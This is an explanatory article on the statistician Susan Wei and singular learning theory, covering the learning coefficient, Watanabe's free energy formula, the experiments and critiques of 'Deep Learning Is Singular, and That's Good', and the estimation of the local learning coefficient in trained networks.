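# Susan Wei and singular learning theory in deep learning

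## Susan Wei's career and the idea of a singular model

Susan Wei is a statistician at Monash University in Melbourne who works on the theory of deep learning. Much of her research draws on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Classical statistics mostly assumes that each setting produces different behaviour, and it usually measures a model's complexity by counting parameters, which works poorly for a network with millions of weights. Wei, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and four colleagues made the case for Watanabe's theory in "Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good" (2022). Wei and Murfet then helped make it possible to estimate the theory's central quantity for a trained network. Timaeus, a non-profit, now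 applies the theory to AI safety.

### Career, group and funding

Wei came to neural networks from conventional statistics. According to her curriculum vitae, she studied mathematics at Berkeley and received a doctorate in statistics from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2014, under Michael Kosorok and J. S. Marron. She then held a postdoctoral post at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, and from 2016 to 2018 she was an assistant professor of biostatistics at the University of Minnesota. Her papers from her time at Minnesota include work on survival analysis and on controlling blood glucose in type 1 diabetes.

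Wei changed subject when she moved to Australia in June 2018. A University of Melbourne profile describes her as a "classically-trained statistician" who has "reinvented herself as a deep learning researcher" since arriving. She spent the second half of 2023 as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in Sydney, and moved to Monash as an associate professor in December 2024. (Her curriculum vitae puts the Google visit in 2024, but the announcement of a January 2024 workshop already mentions the post.) The workshop, Deep Learning Down Under, was an invitation-only week in the coastal town of Lorne, partly funded by Google. Wei organised it with Peter Bartlett, a Berkeley professor who was then head of Google Research Australia.

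Wei's Australian Research Council grant, *Making Machine Learning Fair(er)* (2020), had a different purpose. It provided A$378,953 for statistical methods to counter algorithmic bias. The project treated fairness as a form of invariance, meaning that a model's output should stay the same when certain features of its input change. Wei also wrote papers with the doctoral student Aoqi Zuo on fairness when the causes are only partly known.

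Some of the students closest to the work on singular models have moved elsewhere. Edmund Lau, who began a doctorate under Wei and Murfet in 2020, was a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute by November 2025, according to the programme of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, a six-week meeting that Wei organised with Murfet and Geordie Williamson. Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to the mentor list of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kenyon Ng started a doctorate with Wei in 2022 and has worked on Bayesian deep learning and on variational inference, which replaces a posterior with a simpler distribution fitted to it. Afiq Effiezal Aswadi, formerly Wei's master's student at Melbourne, gives Monash as an affiliation in *What does a Bayes-filtered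 transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, July 2026). The paper studies transformers as Bayesian predictors, which has become Wei's main topic. Nearly all the lectures in Wei's *Recent & Upcoming Talks* for 2024 concern singular models, while those from June 2025 onwards concern transformers. In 2026, Wei leads Monash University's project *Probabilistic Interpretability of Transformers*.

### Model, truth and prior

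Singular learning theory starts from a model, a true distribution and a prior. The model is a family of probability distributions p(y|x, w), one for each setting of the d parameters w. For a neural network, w is the list of weights, and the model assumes that the observed y is the network's output on input x plus random noise. The true distribution q, which generates the data, is unknown and may not belong to the model. The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over the parameters before any data are observed.

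Now suppose that n examples come in. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average over those examples of −log p(y|x, w), so a setting that made the observed answers probable has a low loss. If the noise is Gaussian, this is the familiar squared error, up to constants. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gave to the data, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

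posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

The posterior is a distribution over all parameter settings, whereas ordinary training ends with a single one.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) measures how far the model's distribution p at w is from the true distribution q. It is the average of log(q/p) over data drawn from q, and it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6, the divergence is ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 per toss. This accumulates, so after 200 tosses the wrong model has typically given the data about sixty times less probability than the true one. The expected loss on fresh data, L(w), differs from K(w) only by a constant, so the same values of w minimise both.

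The Fisher information matrix I(w) measures how much the model's distribution changes when the parameters move slightly from w. For a small step δ, the divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately ½ δᵀI(w)δ. If the matrix is positive definite, this term is positive for every nonzero step. Otherwise, the parameters can move in at least one direction along which the divergence is zero to second order in δ.

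### Regular and singular models

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Every other model is singular. For example, a straight line through the origin, y = cx plus noise, is regular as long as x varies, because each slope c gives different predictions and even a small change in c has a detectable effect on them.

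A very small network is enough to break both conditions. Let the input pass through one weight a and then a second weight b, with nothing nonlinear in between, so that f(x) = abx. The settings (a, b) = (2, 3), (6, 1), (1.5, 4) and (−1, −6) all compute 6x. So does every other point on the curve ab = 6, and no amount of data could separate them. With noise of variance one, the Fisher information matrix is the average of x² multiplied by

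| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)², which is zero for every choice of weights. The direction that has no effect is (a, −b), which runs along the curve of equivalent settings.

Replacing ab with a single slope c would remove the degeneracy in this network, but the degeneracy is not the same at every parameter setting. If the true function is zero, K(w) is proportional to a²b², and the best settings form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, that cross at the origin. B can take any value on the first line and a can take any value on the second, while the Fisher information matrix is zero where they cross. Larger networks have the same feature in many places. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value, but they begin to matter once the outgoing weight moves away from zero. No single change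 of variables removes all of this degeneracy, and the amount near the best settings depends on both the true distribution and the network.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's measure of complexity comes from counting how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best. Fix a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it follows the law

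V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that plenty of good settings remain even under a strict tolerance.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two loss functions of two weights. The first is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl. The settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The second is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes. Inside the square where each weight runs from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

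If ε falls a hundredfold, only 1% of the bowl's low-loss area remains, compared with 100^(−1/4), or about 32%, for the second function. At ε = 0.0001, the bowl's low-loss disc covers less than 0.01% of the square, while the second function's low-loss region covers 19%. Halving an already small error takes about λ more bits of precision in the weights, which is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for the second function.

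In a regular model, the loss is bowl-shaped in all d directions and V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2), so the learning coefficient λ is d/2, half the parameter count. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller. For example, the network f(x) = abx has two weights, but its λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter. If the true slope is not zero, this is because the good settings form a thin strip along a curve, with width proportional to √ε. If the true slope is zero, λ is still 1/2, but the logarithmic factor also appears because the good settings surround two crossing lines, which leave extra room near the origin.

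Few losses are simple enough for such a direct calculation, so the general method uses algebraic geometry. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, published in 1964, guarantees new coordinates u in which the excess loss near any best setting becomes a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor that is also essentially a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) and so on. Each coordinate that appears in the loss gives a candidate (h + 1)/2k, and λ is the smallest candidate, so it is always a rational number. The function w₁²w₂⁴ already has the required form, with no stretching. Its candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, and the smaller matches the answer found above. The bowl needs one substitution, w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, which turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches volume by |u|. The candidate is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which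 also matches the earlier answer. Geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, and many papers on neural networks use that name.

Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001 and set out the full theory in the book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). Watanabe, Keisuke Yamazaki, Miki Aoyagi and others went on to bound or calculate the coefficient for particular families of models, including Gaussian mixtures and networks with one hidden layer. Wei and Murfet took up this mathematics well after it was developed.

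### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters to statisticians because it governs how well a whole model accounts for data. The probability that a model gives to a data set, averaged over its prior, is the integral of φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) over all parameter settings. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Watanabe proved that for large n

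F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the training loss at the best parameter setting and the neglected terms grow more slowly than log n.

The second term follows from the volume law by a rough argument. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contributes almost nothing to the integral, because its exponential factor is tiny. The integral therefore depends mainly on the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log n. The rigorous proof requires more, including a condition on how the log-likelihood varies. This condition holds automatically if the model contains the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

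The first term, nL, favors a good fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second favors simplicity, meaning a large volume of good settings, and grows only logarithmically. For a regular model, the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. That criterion penalizes singular models too heavily. For the two-weight network and a million examples, it would subtract 13.8 units of log-probability for complexity, while the correct leading term is 6.9.

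The same tradeoff applies between regions of one model's parameter space. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one region has λ = 20 and another has λ = 30 but a loss lower by 0.001 per example. With 10,000 examples, the second region has an advantage of 10 units from its better fit and a penalty of 92 from its additional complexity, so the posterior concentrates on the simpler region despite its higher loss. With a million examples, the advantage is 1,000 units and the penalty is 138, so the posterior concentrates on the second region. The switch occurs at about 117,000 examples.

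## The argument and experiments of "Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good"

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) released *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* as a preprint in October 2020, with Murfet's name first and a note of equal contribution. The journal version (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022) lists Wei as first and corresponding author. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* accepted it in April 2022, put it online that year and printed it in December 2023. Wei, Murfet and colleagues call the paper an invitation to singular learning theory. Most of its theorems are Watanabe's, and the paper adds two sets of small experiments and an argument that these theorems matter for neural networks.

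### The penalty for parameters

The Bayesian information criterion's penalty of (d/2) log n is very large for a large network. For a network with 500,000 weights (d) trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits (n), the penalty is about 2.7 million units of log-probability. A model that ignored the images and gave every digit a probability of one tenth would have a total loss of only 115,000. The criterion therefore ranks that model above a network that labels every image perfectly. Wei and colleagues remark that anyone who trusted the criterion would almost never choose a deep network.

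The charge comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian fitted at its peak. Near the best setting, the approximation treats the excess loss as ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the displacement from that setting and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The integral of exp(−n · ½ δᵀHδ) over all displacements is

(2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H).

Each of the d directions contributes a factor of n^(−1/2), so the negative logarithm of their product is (d/2) log n. But if the loss is exactly flat in even one direction, the determinant of H is zero and the formula divides by zero. The true integral is still finite because the prior limits how far the flat direction extends, and that direction contributes no factor of n^(−1/2).

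Wei and colleagues prove that this failure is unavoidable in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Every best setting of such a network, apart from trivial ones, therefore has at least one flat direction. Watanabe's penalty of λ log n, by contrast, allows a very large network to give the data a high probability. The argument shows only that this is possible, because in 2022 nobody had a way to find λ for a modern network.

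### Why curvature misleads

Many deep learning researchers believe that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat region of the loss, an idea that dates to 1990s work by Geoffrey Hinton, Sepp Hochreiter and others. They often measure flatness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature in each direction. Wei and colleagues object that these eigenvalues are the wrong measure when some directions are exactly flat.

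Suppose that the excess loss is c₁w₁² + c₂w₂² and so on for d′ of the directions, and that the loss does not change at all in the others. The volume of settings with excess loss below ε is then proportional to

ε^(d′/2) / √(c₁c₂ ⋯ c_d′).

The number of curved directions sets the exponent, while the curvatures affect only the constant in front. Each curved direction adds ½ log n to the free energy, which is 6.9 for a million examples. Making that direction a hundred times less curved lowers the free energy by 2.3, however large n is. In this special case λ is d′/2, half the number of curved directions. A neural network's loss need not have this form, so 2λ may not be a whole number. "Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good" still treats 2λ as the only geometrically meaningful count of a network's effective parameters.

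### Averaging over networks

The paper's result on generalisation concerns the Bayes predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, and Watanabe proved that the expected error is approximately λ/n. Free energy is the total loss of a predictor that sees the examples one at a time and updates after each, so the expected loss on the next example is the increase in free energy from n to n + 1 examples. The λ log n term in the free energy formula increases by about λ/n over that step, which accounts for the expected error.

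Ordinary training gives a single setting instead of an average. The maximum likelihood estimate is the setting with the lowest training loss, and the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the peak of the posterior. The expected error of both is about C/n, where C has a different value for each and comes from the maximum of a random process. In a regular model, C and λ both equal d/2, so averaging brings no advantage to leading order. In a singular model, C is generally larger than λ. (The journal version misprints this step and assigns C/n to the Bayes predictive distribution. The preprint has it right.)

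This complicates the title's claim that singularity is good. Low λ guarantees low error when predictions are averaged over the posterior, but practitioners train by gradient descent and keep one network, for which the relevant constant is C. Wei and colleagues list the relation between gradient descent and the posterior as an open problem. They cite work suggesting that the noise in small-batch training may make the weights approximately follow the posterior. Even then, the trained network would be a single draw from the posterior, so the guarantee for averaged predictions would not apply to it.

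Nobody can compute the full average for a large network, so the authors tested a cheap substitute. They built small networks with three inputs and three outputs, trained all the weights to a MAP estimate, and froze the early layers. They then used a Monte Carlo sampler to draw 1,000 settings of either the last layer (nine weights) or the last two (18 weights), and averaged the predictions. For comparison, they also drew settings from a Laplace approximation. They repeated this on 30 training sets of each size and plotted the average error against 1/n. A lower slope means that the method learns more from the same data. Murfet and colleagues report these slopes for data that a network of the same design had generated:

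| Hidden layers in frozen part | Activation between last two layers | Last layer sampled | Last two layers sampled | MAP estimate | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identity | 6.4 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 2,155 |
| 1 | ReLU | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 1,121 |
| 5 | identity | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2,039 |
| 5 | ReLU | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1,416 |

Sampling beat the MAP estimate in all four networks, though only narrowly in one. The authors expected sampling two layers to work better than sampling one, because it is closer to full averaging, and were surprised that the reverse often happened. They suggest that the sampler handles the singular posterior over two layers poorly. In the table, the reversal is large only in the top row. It is more common in their runs with small-batch training, where the corresponding slopes for the top-row network were 20.7 and 36.7.

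The Laplace approximation broke down numerically over two layers, as the theory predicts. The authors expected it to work over the last layer alone. The output is linear in those nine weights, and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian and the Laplace approximation should reproduce it. Instead, it gave a slope of 2,155, compared with 6.4 for sampling the same weights. This discrepancy probably reflects a fault in the computation and is not evidence about singular models.

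Wei and colleagues also conclude that the results do not depend on realisability, the assumption that some setting of the network's parameters matches the true distribution exactly. The preprint's evidence for this is weak. Its tables for full-batch and small-batch training on unrealisable data contain identical numbers, which looks like a copying error. With five hidden layers in the frozen part, a straight line explains at most 28% of the variation in error.

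### Simple targets

In a singular model, λ should be lower when the true function is simple than when it is complicated, because a network has more ways to represent a simple function. The authors tested this with a ReLU network that has two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. They generated data from versions of the network in which three, four or five units were active, arranged symmetrically around the origin. They then sampled the posterior at five temperatures. Raising the temperature gives the data less weight, so the posterior spreads to parameters that fit the data less well. Watanabe showed that the average total loss rises with temperature at a rate of about λ.

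The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for three, four and five active units. A regular model with 21 parameters would have λ = 10.5 (the journal version prints 10.75). The estimates are in the predicted order, but the evidence for that order is weak. Each estimate averages only three training sets, and the differences between successive estimates, 0.013 and 0.016, are smaller than two of the three standard deviations (0.027 and 0.025; the third is 0.002).

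ReLU networks also fall outside the theory, which requires K(w) to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The kink in a ReLU unit breaks this condition. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a smooth unit, the SiLU, and obtained almost the same values. This agreement was expected because they made the SiLU so steep that it nearly coincides with the ReLU.

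A bigger problem is that the estimates are too small. With all five units active, rescaling gives each unit one flat direction, which leaves 16 of the 21 directions. Small steps in those 16 change the output in independent ways, because the five units bend the function along five different lines. The loss is therefore quadratic in those directions, and λ should be 8. "Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good" calculates the same figure for a loss of this form, but takes its estimate of 0.555 as evidence that the loss has some other form. Differentiating the network's output shows that the loss does have this form. Liam Carroll later worked out the full set of equivalent settings for two-layer ReLU networks of this kind.

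More likely, the sampler was exploring a different part of the posterior. A model with one working parameter has λ = 1/2, close to all three estimates. The temperatures used gave the data about a tenth of their normal weight. At that weight, networks that output only a constant because all their hidden units are switched off may dominate the posterior. If so, the experiment did not measure λ for the true functions. Watanabe's theory still supports the prediction that λ rises with the complexity of the target.

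### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse made the best-known criticism in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Skalse describes a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. It is parameterised so that a needlessly complicated function has a lower λ than a simple one that fits the same data. The learner satisfies all the theory's assumptions, yet it would generalise badly from a small sample. Skalse concludes that good generalisation must depend on which functions a network's parameters make easy to represent, which the theory does not cover.

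Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ does depend on the map from parameters to distributions, as well as on the prior and the truth. That is correct, and Skalse's example works because it uses an awkward map, which affects λ. But Foré did not explain in his reply why the map for neural networks should favour the functions that occur in practice.

Murfet conceded much of this in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, but that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Murfet agreed that some popular accounts had blurred these two questions, and called the title of one introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, "clickbaity". Skalse accepted that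 the polynomial example is pathological and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. By then, Murfet saw the theory's main promise in explaining phase transitions and emergent structure.

Both Skalse and Murfet also doubted whether results for unlimited data apply to real training sets. A later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, develops this objection with a network of 128 tanh units that must learn to output zero. The post splits the network's output into a series of components, each oscillating faster than the last. They shrink so quickly that most would be detectable only with astronomical amounts of data. With less data, the network has fewer effective parameters than λ implies and generalises better. The post puts the true λ at 64, but this appears to be wrong. For the same kind of network, Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian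 Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, list known values of 5.36 with 115 units and 8.36 with 280, so the value for 128 should lie between them. The network would therefore approach its limit with much less data than the post suggests, although perhaps still more than anyone has.

A related doubt concerns realisability, the assumption that the network can match the true distribution exactly. No network does this for images or text, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that even a small mismatch can remove exact singularities. Wei and colleagues also list this as an open problem. They speculate that the power laws relating a language model's loss to its size and data may be a sign of what happens in the unrealisable case.

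Other critics doubt that there is much left to explain. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Position: Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older tools already account for the success of overparameterized models. One, PAC-Bayes, bounds a learner's error by its training error plus a term for how far the learned distribution over parameters has moved from the prior, and the bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters. In Wilson's view, what matters is that a model is flexible and has a soft preference for simple solutions, and many kinds of model can have such a preference.

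This conflicts with the 2022 paper's conclusion that large networks need singularities to generalise well. That conclusion follows from the d/(2n) error of a regular model, a formula that applies only when examples far outnumber parameters. When parameters outnumber examples, even linear regression can predict well if its prior favours small coefficients. Wilson's point is therefore a valid objection to the claim that singularities are necessary. Where Watanabe's result applies, it is more precise than PAC-Bayes, because it gives the leading term of the error, λ/n, while PAC-Bayes gives only an upper bound.

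### A better-shaped approximation

If a Gaussian is the wrong shape for a singular posterior, a natural next step is to look for the right one. Wei and Lau did this for variational inference. They fitted the posterior with a normalising flow, which starts from a fixed base distribution and passes it through a learned, invertible transformation. The base is usually Gaussian. In Hironaka's coordinates, however, a singular posterior has a known form that is not Gaussian. Wei and Lau therefore replaced the Gaussian with a generalized gamma distribution, whose density in each coordinate ξ is proportional to

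ξ^(2kλ−1) · exp(−βξ^(2k)), for ξ between 0 and 1.

With k = 1 and λ = 1/2, this is half of a truncated Gaussian, which suits a regular direction. Other values allow the flatter or more sharply peaked shapes that singular models produce. Computing Hironaka's coordinates is infeasible for all but the simplest models, so the flow has to learn them. Wei and Lau analyse an idealised problem that uses the exact coordinates and has no extra logarithmic factor in the volume law. They prove that the gap between the approximate and true free energy then stays bounded as the sample size n grows. For a poorly matched family, the gap grows in proportion to log n.

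They compared the two bases on ReLU networks, tanh networks and reduced-rank regression (a linear network with a narrow middle layer), using models with 14 to 560 parameters. When the flow was not very expressive, the gamma base gave clearly lower free energy for the ReLU and reduced-rank models at every width. The advantage shrank with the most flexible flow, which can transform a Gaussian into the required shape without a special base. For tanh networks, the Gaussian base sometimes gave lower free energy.

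Better free energy did not reliably bring better predictions. Under exact Bayesian inference, λ governs both, but an approximation can have different coefficients for free energy and prediction error. In one tanh network with 115 hidden units, the gamma base had worse free energy than the Gaussian but better predictions. For ReLU networks, its predictions were not uniformly better than the Gaussian's. The two measures consistently agreed only in reduced-rank regression. Wei and Lau warn against the common practice of ranking variational methods by their test predictions alone. They did not try the method on truly deep networks because normalising flows do not yet scale to them.

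## Measuring the complexity of a trained network: the local learning coefficient

Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, describes a whole model, so two networks with the same architecture and task share one value even if training has led one of them to a much simpler solution. Nobody could calculate λ for large networks, either. Watanabe showed in 2013 how to estimate it by sampling, but Furman and Lau explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) that the sampler has to find the best settings anywhere in parameter space and process the full data set at every step. Lau and colleagues avoid both difficulties by measuring λ only around the weights that training has found, using small batches of data.

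### The coefficient of a single minimum

Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss L, and draw a ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss. V(ε) is now the volume of the settings inside the ball whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks, this volume follows the same law as before, with an exponent λ(w*), called the local learning coefficient (LLC), that depends on the minimum.

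The function w₁²w₂⁴ from the earlier example shows the difference. Its minima form two lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Away from the origin, the loss rises like w₁² near the first line, so the LLC there is 1/2, and like w₂⁴ near the second, so the LLC there is 1/4. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC at any minimum, so it is 1/4.

Like the global coefficient, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. A network with an LLC of 600 needs 600 extra bits, spread across all its weights. A regular model with a million parameters would need 500,000.

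The LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of parameters. Such a change multiplies volumes near w* by a factor between two positive constants, which alters the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. This matters because Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change some measures of flatness without changing the network's output. A measure that changes in this way cannot explain why one trained network generalises better than another. The volume at a fixed tolerance also depends on the choice of parameters, and only taking the limit of small ε removes that dependence.

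The LLC depends on the model, however, which is relevant to Skalse's criticism. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 for the simple function and 1/16 for the lookup table, so this model is biased towards the table. They accept that a low LLC cannot by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. They suspect that networks differ from such contrived models because weights act more like source code than like tuning constants, but they have not proved it.

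### Building the estimator

The estimator starts from a local version of the free energy, with the integral restricted to the ball:

F(w*) = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n.

If F(w*) were known, subtracting n Lₙ(w*) and dividing by log n would give the LLC. But the integral is intractable, and confining a sampler to a ball is awkward in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian pull towards the trained weights, and sample from

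p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The number γ sets the strength of the pull. The inverse temperature β sets the weight of the data, and they choose β = 1/log n. Watanabe had shown that, at this temperature, the average of n Lₙ(w) over the posterior equals the free energy to leading order. Substituting this average for F(w*) gives the estimator:

λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*).

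The volume law shows why this works. The volume of settings with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior weights them by exp(−nβε). Excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. The temperature matters because a finite data set makes Lₙ differ randomly from L. With β = 1/log n, the resulting error in the estimate is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is small relative to λ when λ is large.

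In an invented example, a network trained on 50,000 images has a loss of 0.02, and nβ is 50,000 / log 50,000, or about 4,621. If the average loss of the sampled networks is 0.15, the estimate is 4,621 × (0.15 − 0.02), or about 600. If a second network has the same training loss but a sampled average of 0.085, its estimate is about 300. The same disturbance raises the second network's loss half as much, so it counts as simpler.

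Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) supplies the samples. Starting from w*, it repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

where η is the step size, Lₘ is the loss on a small batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each direction. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step. The early part of the run, before the loss levels off, does not count towards the average.

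The theory does not cover every step. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the Gaussian pull gives the same coefficient as the ball, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. They also use the training data twice, since the trained weights minimise the training loss Lₙ rather than the expected loss L.

### Tests with known and unknown answers

Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with an older sampler that uses the full data set, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. But testing whether the estimates are accurate requires a network whose true coefficient is known.

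Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another, meet that need. A single matrix can compute the same function as the whole network, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the networks' minima are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their global learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. The largest class had up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates agreed closely with the values from Aoyagi's formula across the whole range, including when gradient descent had found the minimum.

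Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best settings, while the experiment measured the LLC at one of them. The formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the true LLC at that setting, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. The close agreement suggests that the difference was usually small.

Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR10 collection of small photographs. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) one at a time, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates (from 0.005 to 0.2), smaller batches (from 1,024 images down to 16) and higher momentum (from 0 to 0.9) all went with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The LLC distinguished these networks even though the training loss fell to zero in most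 runs and so could not tell them apart.

These estimates are useful only for comparison, because nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet to calibrate them against. The sampler's settings also affect their size. In the learning-rate runs, SGLD took 3,000 steps with η = 2 × 10⁻⁷. Along a flat direction, the noise would move a weight by only about √(3,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷), or 0.024, whereas the Gaussian pull with γ = 1 would allow a typical distance of 1. The length of the run, more than γ, therefore determined how far the sampler explored. Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of runs so that such effects would be similar for every network. Even so, the experiment shows only that LLC and accuracy respond to the same training choices, not that a lower LLC causes better accuracy.

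Lau and colleagues released a first version of the paper in 2023 under a different title, with more emphasis on the mathematics. The final version appeared in the proceedings of AISTATS 2025, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics held in May.

### How far to trust the sampler

The step size has the largest effect on the estimate. If it is too small, the sampler stays close to w* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. If γ is too large, the pull toward w* outweighs the effect of the loss's shape. If γ is too small, the sampler may move to a region with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative.

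Lau and colleagues recommend a check from an older sampling method that accepts or rejects each step based on its numerical error. They calculate the acceptance probability without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. Their appendix advises a larger step size when the average is below this range, but this appears to be a mistake, since larger steps cause more error. Tuning still involves judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), released in November, rejects settings if plots of the sampled loss spike or fail to level off, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

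More fundamentally, no theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the right distribution for these models. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual proofs require a limit, typically linear, on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. Such growth can make the full-data version of the algorithm diverge. SGLD still gives good local estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland say that why it does so is an open problem.

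They also built a stricter test, which generates deep linear networks at minima whose exact LLC is known, including minima less degenerate than the extreme case covered by Aoyagi's formula. They compared five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters, although they could test the less degenerate minima only on networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, performed best. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and failed conspicuously when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

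Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima, though it was accurate at the others. A more degenerate minimum has a lower true LLC, so underestimating it makes the gap between two networks look larger than it is. This would not change their ranking, but the ResNet results came from plain SGLD and may exaggerate the differences.

### Exact values and upper bounds

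Samplers could be tested more thoroughly if more exact values were known. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, August 2026) presents the first algorithm that finds the exact LLC whenever the divergence K(w) behaves like a polynomial in two parameters. The algorithm plots each term of the polynomial as a point whose coordinates are the two exponents, then shades everything above and to the right of these points, together with the area between them. If the diagonal enters the shaded region at (δ, δ), the coefficient is 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴, the only point is (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and the coefficient is 1/4, as before.

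This rule can fail in the wrong coordinates. For (w₁ − w₂)² it gives 1, but replacing w₁ − w₂ with a single variable gives the correct answer, 1/2. Earlier methods for finding suitable coordinates could run forever, while the new algorithm always stops. Practical networks have many more than two parameters, so the algorithm is still far from applying to them.

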